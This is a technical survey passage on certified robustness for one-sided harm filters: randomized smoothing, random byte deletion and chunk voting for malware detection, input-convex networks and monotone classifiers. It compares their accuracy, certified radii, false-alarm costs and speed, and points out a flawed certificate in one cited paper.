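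Protecting even a single class can also reduce accuracy on larger problems. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, making "street sign" the sensitive class raised the certified share of street signs from 70% under SmoothAdv to 84%, but overall accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. The certified shares are imprecise because each class has only 50 test images, but the accuracy figures are based on many more.

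### Dogs that become cats

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which inputs are misclassified more often because of the extra protection. On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues' network misclassified 11.1% of cats, compared with 40.1% for MACER, but it mistook 44.3% of dogs for cats, compared with 13.6% for MACER.

If cats stand for harmful inputs, these dogs are false alarms. The overall figures don't reveal them, since accuracy across all ten classes rose slightly. Even across the nine classes other than cats, average accuracy seems to have fallen by only one or two points, because the errors were concentrated among dogs, the class that most resembles cats.

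Xin and colleagues consider the extra errors on dogs acceptable under their cost matrix, which sets the cost of a false alarm to zero. An operator who cares about harmless traffic can't set that cost to zero in training, even if the certificate needs to cover only one direction.

### Skin lesions

The test closest to a two-class safety filter used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, about one in six of them malignant. The network had to classify each lesion as malignant or benign, and calling a malignant lesion benign counted as ten times as bad as the reverse. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

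| Training | Accuracy | Malignant, detected | Malignant, certified at 0.5 | Benign, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 97% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | over 99% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 95% |
| Margin loss with costs | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% | 92% |

A program that called every lesion benign would also be about 83% accurate. SmoothMix, another cost-blind method, comes close to doing this. It has the second-highest accuracy in the table but misses more than 99% of malignant lesions.

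Training with the margin loss produced certificates for nearly three times as many malignant lesions as Gaussian training. But it also raised the false-alarm rate from about 3% to about 8%, and the classifier still missed 59% of malignant lesions without any attack, too many for doctors to rely on it even with a certificate.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model, because Xin and colleagues didn't compare the methods at the same false-alarm rate. A network trained with Gaussian noise would detect and certify more malignant lesions if it flagged any lesion that received at least, say, 20% of the votes for malignant, but it would also raise more false alarms.

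### Comparison with bounds on the output

Xin and colleagues also compared their margin loss with Zhang and Evans's method on CIFAR-10, for changes of ℓ2 size 0.25. When the only costly error was mistaking a cat for one particular other class, Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4% of cats with an overall accuracy of 61.2%, while the margin loss certified 93.5% with an overall accuracy of 80.9%.

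The 20-point difference in accuracy shows how much a designer can gain by switching to smoothing. It does not isolate the effect of the margin loss, because smoothing can use a much deeper network, and a network trained with plain Gaussian noise already reached 79.3% accuracy. In two tests with unequal costs, the accuracy gaps were smaller, at 1.5 and 5.6 points, and the margin loss had the lower robust cost in both.

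### Deleting bytes at random

Gaussian noise makes no sense for a program file because its bytes are codes, not quantities. Attackers also insert and delete bytes, which shifts everything after them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the noise with random deletion. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability q, runs a malware detector on what remains of each copy, and takes a vote. The certificate covers any mix of up to r byte insertions, deletions and substitutions, which means any file within edit distance r of the original.

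Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability qʳ, the random deletions remove all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. The attack can therefore change the vote only in the other cases, so the share of harmful votes falls by at most 1 − qʳ. If that share was p, the file stays blocked as long as

$$p - (1 - q^r) \ge t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1 + t - p)}{\log q}.$$

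Huang and colleagues show that substitutions are the worst case, so the same limit holds for insertions and deletions.

The method needs very high deletion rates. At q = 99.5% and a threshold of 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies 138 bytes. Each copy keeps only one byte in 200, but 1,000 copies together cover nearly the whole file. Huang and colleagues tested the method with MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on two collections of Windows programs.

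| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the classifier was certifiably correct on 91% of Sleipnir2 files for up to 128 edits. Results on VTFeed were much worse, with accuracy falling 12 points for a radius of 68 bytes. VTFeed is probably the more realistic test, since its files came from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal, while the benign files in Sleipnir2 came from a single Windows installation with about 300 added packages.

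### A larger radius with no more false alarms

Huang and colleagues then lowered the vote threshold to favour malicious files. They kept the false-alarm rate at 0.5% throughout by making the underlying detector stricter about judging copies malicious. These results are for Sleipnir2 with 99.5% of bytes deleted.

| Vote threshold | Misses | False alarms | Median radius, malicious | Median radius, benign |
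|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes |
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 455 bytes | 20 bytes |
| 5% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 578 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 7.1% | 0.5% | 582 bytes | 1 byte |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 0.5% | 506 bytes | 0 bytes |

At a threshold of 5%, the certified radius for malicious files was more than four times as large as at 50%, with no increase in misses or false alarms. This is strong evidence for one-sided certification, because the benign pass rate stayed the same and the only loss was in the certified radius for benign files.

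The gain is possible because the filter has two thresholds, one for judging each copy and one for counting the votes. A stricter detector flags fewer copies of benign files, so only a few of these files receive even 5% of the votes needed to call them malicious. It still flags nearly every copy of most malicious files, and an attacker then has to overturn 95% of the votes instead of half. Lowering the vote threshold below 5% brings no further gain, because the detector has become so strict that it also flags fewer copies of malicious files.

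Random deletion also suits one-sided certificates better than Gaussian noise does. With Gaussian noise, lowering the threshold increases the radii of harmful inputs and decreases those of benign inputs by the same amount. With deletion and unanimous votes, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% increases the harmful radius by 459 bytes and decreases the benign radius by only 128.

Two details make the result less impressive. Huang and colleagues set the false-alarm rate on the same test files they used to measure it, so new files might trigger slightly more alarms. Smoothing had also already increased misses before they moved the threshold. The unsmoothed detector missed 1.8% of malware at the same false-alarm rate, while the smoothed ones missed about 7%.

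### How large real attacks are

A certificate that covers edits of a few hundred bytes is enough to stop some attacks. Huang and colleagues ran a set of widely used malware-detection rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules by editing that many bytes. Two published attacks that alter only file headers change a median of 17 and 58 bytes.

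Other attacks are far larger. One moves blocks of code around and changes a median of 17,200 bytes. Another, GAMMA, appends sections of benign programs and changes about 2.1 million bytes. Huang and colleagues compare GAMMA to the good-word attacks on spam filters. Smoothing gives no guarantee at these sizes. In tests where smoothing deleted 97% of bytes, GAMMA's success rate fell from 99% to 54% on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76% to 100% on VTFeed.

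Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, designed a detector for such large insertions. It cuts a file into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. One inserted block can add at most as many benign votes as the chunks it occupies, plus one. If malicious chunks outnumber benign ones by at least that many, the verdict is certain to hold. The certificate is deterministic because the method uses no random sampling. Before cutting the file, the detector pads every section to a whole number of chunks so that an insertion doesn't shift the later ones.

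With MalConv as the underlying network, accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% without chunks. Certified accuracy was 94.9% when the inserted block was a tenth as long as the file and 85.6% when it was half as long. It fell to zero when the block was as long as the file, because there could then be as many benign chunks as malicious ones. A lower vote threshold would help here too. If a tenth of the chunks were enough to block a file, an attacker hiding a fully malicious file would have to add benign content about nine times its length. The filter would then also block any benign file in which a tenth of the chunks looked suspicious.

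These percentages amount to many more bytes than the few hundred RS-Del can certify, but they cover a different kind of change. A file of 100,000 bytes has about 200 chunks, and an attacker who changes one byte in each of 100 chunks might change half of the votes. RS-Del can certify a file against 100 scattered edits but not against one long insertion.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked their own version of RS-Del with 10,000 bytes of optimized padding. Its detection rate fell from 97.8% to 73.8%, while the chunk-based detector's fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%. However, they deleted only 3% of bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues, who designed RS-Del, deleted between 90% and 99.9%, so the test is weak evidence of how the original version would perform.

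A fixed deletion rate also suits some files better than others. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes leaves about 50 in a 10,000-byte program and about 5,000 in a million-byte program. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the rate with properties of the input, such as its length, and reports better trade-offs between accuracy and robustness over a wider range of inputs.

### A certificate that doesn't hold

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to 2,381 features that describe a Windows program, such as its headers and imported libraries. In each copy, it sets a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. The training is one-sided because it adds altered copies of malicious files only. Clean accuracy was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for an ordinary detector.

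They then compute the radius with the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) from Cohen and colleagues. The proof of that formula requires noise on every feature, but here a given feature reaches the detector unchanged in 72% of the copies. Suppose the detector calls a file malicious whenever one feature is below 1, and a malicious file has a value of 0.99 for that feature. The detector then calls about 96% of the file's copies malicious, so with their noise level of 0.3 the formula gives a radius of about 0.5. But raising the feature by 0.02 makes the detector call most of the copies benign. The detector may still resist attacks in practice, but the formula doesn't prove that it resists all attacks within the computed radius.

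The practical evidence is also limited. Giri and colleagues attacked the detector with a program that rewrites malware without changing what it does. Without smoothing, the detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, so smoothing could add almost nothing. Smoothing made a clear difference only when they added random noise to the features, which is a much weaker test than an attack aimed at the smoothed detector.

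### The cost of voting

Every smoothed filter has to classify many copies of each input, even when no one needs a certificate. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each verdict and another 4,000 for each certificate. An ordinary detector processed the roughly 14,000 test files of Sleipnir2 in 5 minutes. With 95% of bytes deleted, the smoothed detector took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file. On VTFeed, the times were 4 minutes and 500 hours.

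Better software could greatly reduce these times. For a one-megabyte file, generating 1,000 shortened copies took about 10 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the network classified them all in less than a tenth of a second. Larger networks would gain less from faster copying. A language-model filter that processes a whole conversation would have to do so hundreds of times for each request.

A one-sided filter can skip the 4,000 certification copies for every input it passes, which in most services is nearly all of the traffic. It could stop voting early when the first hundred copies are all classified as benign, if the operator allows for the extra chance of a miss. It would still need far more computation than an unsmoothed filter or convex classifiers, which need no sampling.

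## Convex classifiers that certify one class in closed form

Pfrommer and colleagues designed a network that can certify an input without noisy copies. A short formula gives the certified radius from the input's harm score and the score's slope at that input. The formula relies on the score being convex, and it works only for inputs the network classifies as harmful.

### Building a convex score

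A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl is convex and a dome is not. The network follows an earlier design by Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter. From an input x, it computes

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_1x+b_1), \qquad z_l = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_l z_{l-1} + C_l x + b_l), \qquad g(x) = A_L z_{L-1} + C_L x + b_L,$$

where all the weights in A₂ to A_L are zero or positive. The other weights can have either sign.

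The score g is convex because every step preserves convexity. A weighted sum of the raw inputs is linear, and therefore convex whatever the signs of the weights. Applying a ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function, because the ReLU is itself convex and never decreases. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex. A negative weight on a hidden unit could make that unit's contribution concave, so Pfrommer and colleagues reset any such weight to zero during training.

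The filter can first apply a feature map φ, a fixed transformation of the input. This map must be Lipschitz with a known constant K, meaning that changing the input by a distance d changes the features by at most Kd. For colour photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues used φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour in the data set. This map gives the signed and absolute difference of each colour value from the average, and its K is 2 for the ℓ1 norm, √2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞.

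### From a tangent plane to a certified radius

Suppose the filter blocks x when g(φ(x)) is above zero. (Any other threshold can be subtracted from g.) Let ∇g be the gradient of g at φ(x), meaning the list of its slopes with respect to each feature. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so for every change δ to the input,

$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) + \nabla g \cdot \big(\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi(x)\big).$$

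The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. If the features move by a distance D, the term can't fall below −D times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the steepest rate at which the tangent plane can fall per unit of distance. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Since the features move by at most K‖δ‖,

$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) - K\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert_{*}\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

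The right-hand side stays above zero, and the input stays blocked, as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;<\; r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{K\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert_{*}}.$$

The radius is therefore large when the score is high and the slope is gentle. Where the score has a kink, any plane that touches the graph from below can be used as the tangent plane. The gradient can be zero at a blocked input only if the filter blocks everything, because a level tangent plane above zero keeps every score above zero.

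As an example, take g(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 with no feature map, so K is 1. Four ReLUs are enough to compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The filter passes inputs in a diamond around the origin and blocks the rest. The score is 2 at (2, 1) and 4 at (4, 1), and the gradient is (1, 1) at both points.

| Measure of change | Dual norm of gradient | Certified radius at (2, 1) | Certified radius at (4, 1) | True distance to the diamond from (4, 1) |
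|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three radii at (2, 1) are exact, because the diamond's corner at (1, 0) lies at exactly those distances. At (4, 1), two of the radii are smaller than the true distances to the diamond. For example, the tangent plane reaches zero at (2, −1), where the true score is still 2.

### Why benign verdicts get no such certificate

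To certify a benign verdict, the operator needs to know how high the score can rise, but a tangent plane gives only a lower limit on it. For example, if g(x) = max(0, 10x) − 1, a benign input at x = −0.1 has a score of −1 and a slope of zero, so the tangent line never reaches the threshold. But moving the input to 0.2 raises its score to 1, and the filter blocks it.

Convexity does allow a slower certificate for benign verdicts if there is no feature map. A convex score is highest at a corner of the ℓ1 ball, so if the classifier labels every corner benign, it labels the whole ball benign. A digit image of 784 pixels requires 1,568 scores for each radius. An ℓ∞ ball has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, far too many to check.

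Pfrommer and colleagues use a single score instead of computing one for each class and choosing the highest, as many classifiers do. With two convex scores, the decision would depend on their difference, which is generally neither convex nor concave, so the tangent argument would fail for both classes. For problems with more classes, they suggest making the harmful class's score convex and the others concave, or placing a convex filter in front of an ordinary classifier. They tried the second option on Malimg, a collection of malware files displayed as images. The convex filter separated malware from supposedly clean files, and a standard network then sorted the malware into 24 families. The combined system classified 96.5% of files correctly.

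### The benign region has to be convex

Without a feature map, the inputs that the filter passes form a convex region, so if it passes two inputs, it also passes every weighted average of them. This suits data in which the benign inputs resemble each other and the harmful ones differ from them in many directions, but not data in which harmful inputs lie between separate groups of benign ones. For example, if inputs at 1 and 3 on a line are benign and an input at 2 is harmful, a convex filter has to either pass the harmful input or block a benign one.

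A feature map can get around this. Suppose harmful inputs cluster near the origin and benign ones surround them in a ring. Any convex region that contains the ring also contains the cluster. If the features include |x₁| and |x₂|, however, the score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is linear in the features and therefore convex in them. It is positive for the harmful inputs near the origin and negative for the benign ones further out.

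However, the feature map makes the certificate more conservative. At the origin, where this score is 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.5 in all three norms, while the true distances to the boundary are 1 in ℓ1, 0.71 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞.

The choice of which class to certify can also affect accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Without a feature map, accuracy was 60.2% when they certified cats, so that the dogs had to fit in the convex region, and 66.4% when they certified dogs. With the feature map, the accuracies were 72.6% and 72.4%. They also trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits. The median certified radius was usually similar whichever digit of a pair they certified, with a few exceptions such as 1 and 9.

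### A perfect fit exists in theory

Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, even with the restriction to nonnegative weights, these networks can match any convex filter on a bounded region, except on a set of inputs whose volume can be made arbitrarily small. The networks may have to be large, though. *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes* (2026) notes that shallow convex networks can approximate every convex function but may need a great many parameters. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a convex function built from ReLUs that no network with the same restriction and two hidden layers of two neurons each can compute.

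A more serious limit is that there may be no convex region that contains the benign inputs and leaves out the harmful ones. Pfrommer and colleagues call data convexly separable if such a region exists. For each of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10's training set, they searched for the closest weighted average of the 5,000 dogs, and they did the same for each dog using the cats. Every average was at least 52 away from the image in ℓ1 distance, and a typical one was about 295 away. The smallest convex region containing all the dogs therefore contains no cats, so some convex network must classify all 10,000 images correctly.

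That network might be useless on new images. Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier findings that no test image in CIFAR-10 is a weighted average of training images. A filter that passed only weighted averages of its training dogs would have a benign pass rate of 100% on training images and 0% on test images. A practical filter must accept a larger region that still excludes the cats, and the separability result doesn't show that such a region exists.

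Pfrommer and colleagues also proved a theorem to explain why image data might be convexly separable. Draw M harmful and N benign points at random, with each of their d coordinates uniform between −1 and 1. The probability that they are convexly separable is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\right)^{d},$$

and it is 1 if d is at least M + N.

The first part follows from considering each coordinate separately. If every harmful point has a lower value than every benign point in some coordinate, a slab containing the benign values separates the classes. The fraction in the formula is the probability that this happens in a given coordinate, and each extra coordinate gives another chance for it to happen. The second part holds because a flat boundary can separate the points, however they are labelled, when there are at least as many dimensions as points.

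The theorem provides little support for convex filters in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and there are 10,000 cat and dog images, so the second part doesn't apply and the first gives a lower bound of practically zero on the probability. The true probability may be much higher. The theorem also concerns random points with arbitrary labels, which a filter can only memorize, so it doesn't predict how many new benign inputs would pass.

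### Why training falls short

In practice, the trained networks fit their training data far from perfectly. With no feature map and no cropped or flipped copies of the images, the network that certified cats reached only 73.4% accuracy on the training images and 57.3% on test images, where guessing would score 50%. The network that certified dogs reached 77.2% and 63.9%. Pfrommer and colleagues left open the problem of training a convex network to 100% accuracy on the training set.

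The starting weights are part of the difficulty. Researchers normally draw them at random from a distribution centred on zero, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Nonnegative weights don't allow this cancellation, so the average signal drifts from layer to layer and the neurons within a layer become correlated. Pfrommer and colleagues started with very small positive weights, which helped stabilize training, and hoped that someone would find a more principled method.

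Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, derived a way to set the initial weights of these networks. They draw positive weights from a log-normal distribution and add biases that cancel the drift those weights cause. They choose the distribution's mean and variance so that the correlation between neurons stays at one half in every layer. With this initialisation, their convex networks learned faster and did better on new data, and one matched the performance of an ordinary network. They applied the method to drug discovery, so it is unclear how much it would help a certified filter.

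Hoedt and Klambauer also mention a proposal to increase the capacity of convex networks by subtracting one from another. A filter built this way could have benign regions of any shape, but it would lose its certificate for the same reason as a filter that compares two convex scores.

### Accuracy, radii and speed

Pfrommer and colleagues compared their classifiers with existing methods on four tasks: handwritten 3s and 8s, malware from Malimg, shirts and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They used up to 1,000 test images for each task. They set each method's threshold so that the method was about equally accurate on both classes.

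The alternatives included randomized smoothing, a deterministic variant of it called splitting noise, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN. Two others were networks with built-in Lipschitz limits. One used "Cayley" layers, which preserve ℓ2 distances, and the other used neurons that compute ℓ∞ distances. The table shows clean accuracy and, in the last column, the average time to certify an image of a cat or dog.

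| Method | 3s and 8s | Malimg | Shirts | Cats and dogs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% | 0.0018 |
| Smoothing, Gaussian noise | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% | 5.8 |
| Splitting noise | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 0.77 |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% | 9.1 |
| Cayley layers | 100% | – | 87.5% | 76.1% | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 100% | – | 79.4% | – | – |

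The convex classifiers compared best in the ℓ1 norm, where their certified radii matched or exceeded those of every other method on all four tasks and were about a hundred times those of smoothing on Malimg. In ℓ2, their radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. In ℓ∞, they were comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN, but the ℓ∞-distance networks did much better on digits and shirts.

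The ℓ1 radii are large because the formula divides the score by the steepest slope. Suppose a blocked image has a score of 2 that depends on 1,000 pixels, each with a slope of 0.001. The ℓ1 radius is 2 / 0.001 = 2,000, while the ℓ2 radius is about 63 and the ℓ∞ radius is 2. In a larger image, the score usually depends less on any one pixel, so the ℓ1 radius increases. This doesn't increase the ℓ∞ radius, because its formula divides by the sum of all the pixels' slopes.

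The convex classifiers didn't have the highest clean accuracy on any task. The Cayley networks, which can certify both classes, were more accurate on all three tasks where they were tested, including by 8 points on cats and dogs. Some other comparisons are unfair to the alternatives. α,β-CROWN was the only method to rival the convex classifiers' ℓ1 radii, but it was limited to a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units because its running time grows exponentially with network size. The small network may explain its low accuracy on cats and dogs.

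The convex classifiers have a much clearer advantage in speed. The formula needs one forward pass for the score and one backward pass for the gradient. Certifying a Malimg file took 0.003 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. The smoothing tests used only 10,000 noisy copies per input and extrapolated the radii to 100,000 copies, so the full procedure would probably have taken longer. The convex certificates are also deterministic.

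Two-sided methods can also be fast. Cayley layers took 0.044 seconds for a cat or dog image and were faster than the convex classifier on digits. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that Lipschitz networks add no computing time when classifying an input, and lists them among the three most popular certification methods, with formal verification and smoothing.

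### A malware test without any goodware

The Malimg test is the closest of the four to a real safety filter, but it contained no benign programs. Licensing generally prevents researchers from sharing clean software, so Pfrommer and colleagues used 2,949 files from the largest malware family, Allaple.A, as the benign class and an equal number from the other 24 families as the harmful class. The 97.9% accuracy therefore means that the filter passed about 98% of the files in one malware family. A single family is probably much easier to enclose in a convex region than the whole range of legitimate software, so a real filter might raise many more false alarms.

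For four common families, the certified ℓ1 radii ranged from roughly 5,000 to 12,000. Each image has 262,144 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so an attacker could rewrite 2% to 5% of the bytes without getting the file past the filter. Huang and colleagues' certificates for Windows programs covered only a few hundred bytes, but they allowed for insertions and deletions. A single byte inserted at the start of a file shifts everything after it, which could change most of the pixels and easily exceed the ℓ1 radii.

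### Reading the benign pass rate

At balanced thresholds, the clean accuracy in the comparison table roughly equals the benign pass rate, so the convex classifier would block about 1% of benign digits, 17% of benign shirts and 32% of benign animals. These figures don't show how much benign traffic one-sided certification recovers, because the methods' certified detection rates differ.

Larger radii also meant more false alarms on benign inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues penalized steep gradients during training because the radius formula divides by the gradient's size. On cats and dogs, clean accuracy was 72.6% with no penalty, 68.0% with the penalty they chose and 65.8% with the strongest one they tried. At balanced thresholds, their chosen penalty therefore raised the false alarm rate from about 27% to 32%.

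For the digits, Pfrommer and colleagues also plotted the full asymmetric certified accuracy surface, which is easy to compute for a convex classifier. Raising the threshold by t subtracts t from the score and leaves the gradient unchanged, so the radius becomes

$$r_t(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x)) - t}{K\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert_{*}}.$$

At the point (2, 1) in the earlier example, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 reduces the ℓ1 radius from 2 to 1.5. One forward and one backward pass per image are enough to calculate the radius at all thresholds.

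The surface therefore covers stricter thresholds than the balanced one, but it can't show what would happen at Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.1%, because 0.1% of the roughly 500 benign test images is half an image.

### Combining several convex pieces

Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, remove the restriction to a single convex region. Their score is the lowest of several convex scores, each of which is the highest of several weighted sums of the input:

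$$g(x) = \min_i \max_j \big(a_{ij}\cdot x + b_{ij}\big).$$

The filter passes an input if any of the convex scores is low enough, so the benign region is a union of convex regions and need not be convex itself. For example, if the inputs 1 and 3 are benign and 2 is harmful, the score min(|x − 1|, |x − 3|) − 0.5 classifies all three correctly. Anderson and colleagues proved that a minimum of convex scores can express any ReLU network, but they left efficient conversion of existing networks to future work.

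The guarantee is still one-sided. A harmful verdict holds as long as every convex piece stays above the threshold, so the filter can certify it by finding the lowest value of each piece over the perturbation set. Anderson and colleagues combine these searches into one convex optimization problem. Under mild conditions, solving it gives the exact worst case and the attack that achieves it, so the certificate avoids the slack in the tangent-plane formula.

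They tested a filter with 15 convex pieces on the same 3s and 8s, certifying the 3s against ℓ∞ changes. Its certified radii were larger than those α,β-CROWN found for a standard network with 100 hidden units and similar clean accuracy. However, they had trained the two networks against attacks of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference. Checking one image at one radius took 0.48 seconds, compared with 3.67 seconds for α,β-CROWN and less than 0.002 seconds for the tangent-plane formula. A single convex region already separates these digits with 99% accuracy, so the test does not show whether extra pieces would reduce false alarms on harder data such as the cats and dogs.

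## Monotone classifiers, which added content cannot fool

A convex classifier certifies changes only up to a certain size, but someone hiding malware among harmless code can add as much of it as they like. A monotone classifier resists additions of any size, because its harm score s never falls when a feature is added or increased. For any two lists of features x and x′,

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every feature } i \;\Longrightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x').$$

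If a monotone classifier blocks a program, it also blocks every version of that program with extra features, so every detection is certified against such additions. The drawback is that the classifier can't count any feature an attacker can add as evidence that a program is harmless, because adding a feature must never lower the score.

### A five-feature example

Suppose a filter for Android apps checks five yes-or-no features. An ordinary version adds 3 to an app's score if it sends text messages, 2 if it hides its icon and 1 if it reads the user's contacts. It subtracts 2 each for a payment library and a crash-reporting library, since both are common in legitimate apps. A monotone version sets the two negative weights to zero. Both versions block any app with a score above 2.

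| App | Features | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware A | Sends texts, hides icon | 5 | 5 |
| Malware A, padded | Sends texts, hides icon, both libraries | 1 | 5 |
| Malware B | Sends texts, reads contacts | 4 | 4 |
| Messaging app | Sends texts, reads contacts, both libraries | 0 | 4 |
| Puzzle game | Both libraries | −4 | 0 |

The ordinary filter classifies all four unaltered apps correctly, but an attacker can get malware A through by adding the two libraries. The monotone filter blocks both versions of malware A, but it also blocks the messaging app. Raising its threshold to 4 lets through both the messaging app and malware B.

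Other weights wouldn't help. The messaging app has all of malware B's features and two more, so every monotone filter gives it at least as high a score. Filters that aren't monotone have the same problem once an attacker pads malware B with both libraries. Its five features then match the messaging app's, and any filter that uses only those features must classify both the same way. To stop padded copies of malware B, the operator has to block the messaging app or find a sixth feature that separates them.

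### Early monotone detectors

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are nonnegative and its activation functions never decrease. The convex networks of Pfrommer and colleagues need nonnegative weights on their hidden units, and a monotone network also needs them on the raw inputs. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) started with a malware classifier whose weights were all nonnegative, then loosened the restrictions to improve its accuracy. William Fleshman and colleagues also trained linear models and neural networks with nonnegative weights in 2018. According to Herzog and colleagues, this stopped every evasion of the linear models and nearly every evasion of the neural networks.

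Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained and tested the classifiers on more than a million programs from VirusTotal. Before training, they worked out which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. Imported functions are easier to add than to remove, so they can safely raise the malware score. An attacker can strip a digital signature from a file but has trouble getting malware signed by a trusted company, so a signature can safely lower the score. A monotone filter can therefore use benign evidence that attackers can't easily fake.

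Incer and colleagues discarded features that an attacker can change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories in an earlier detector, one of them only in part. The resulting filter detected 62% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That was about 13% lower than the detection rate of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, a loss they call the "cost of security". Part of this loss comes from discarding features, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of monotonicity.

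Signatures have turned out to be easier to obtain than this analysis assumed. Microsoft reports that several malware families carried trusted certificates, in many cases because the attackers had impersonated real businesses. The monotone models it added to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 ignore signatures and all other benign evidence. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both kinds and combines their outputs with another classifier. One of the monotone models blocks malware that the others miss on about 200,000 devices a month. However, the combined verdict keeps the guarantee only if an ordinary model's low score can never outweigh a monotone model's high one.

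Monotonicity can also help when nobody is attacking. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, most of them at Kaspersky Lab, studied filters that watch a program as it runs and stop it when its score gets too high. They trained models on 2.9 million activity logs and tested them on 1.2 million. They measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one. On complete logs, an ordinary network had an AUC of 99.9998% and the best monotone one 99.38%, so the monotone network ranked about 6 pairs in a thousand wrongly, compared with about 2 in a million for the ordinary one.

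A filter that watches a running program has to act before the log is complete, so they also ranked programs by the highest score reached at any point. On a sample of 1,000 logs, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 51%, barely better than guessing. It had learned to offset suspicious activity with benign activity, so its score rose and fell as a program ran. The monotone networks' AUC did not change, because their scores are highest at the end of the log. In one example, a monotone network's score for a piece of ransomware crossed the threshold after about 350 events, when some files could still be saved.

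### Features that attackers can only raise

A monotone classifier gives no protection if the attacker can lower the features it reads. Gimenez and colleagues define robustness over every program that an attacker can make from a detected one, and they proved two propositions about how the features and the classifier relate. Let φ(P) be the features of program P and, as before, write P ⪯ P′ if the attacker can turn P into P′.

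According to the first proposition, a detector is robust if the attacker's transformations never lower any feature and the classifier is monotone. If P ⪯ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), so P′ scores at least as high as P. Therefore, if P scores at or above the threshold, P′ does too.

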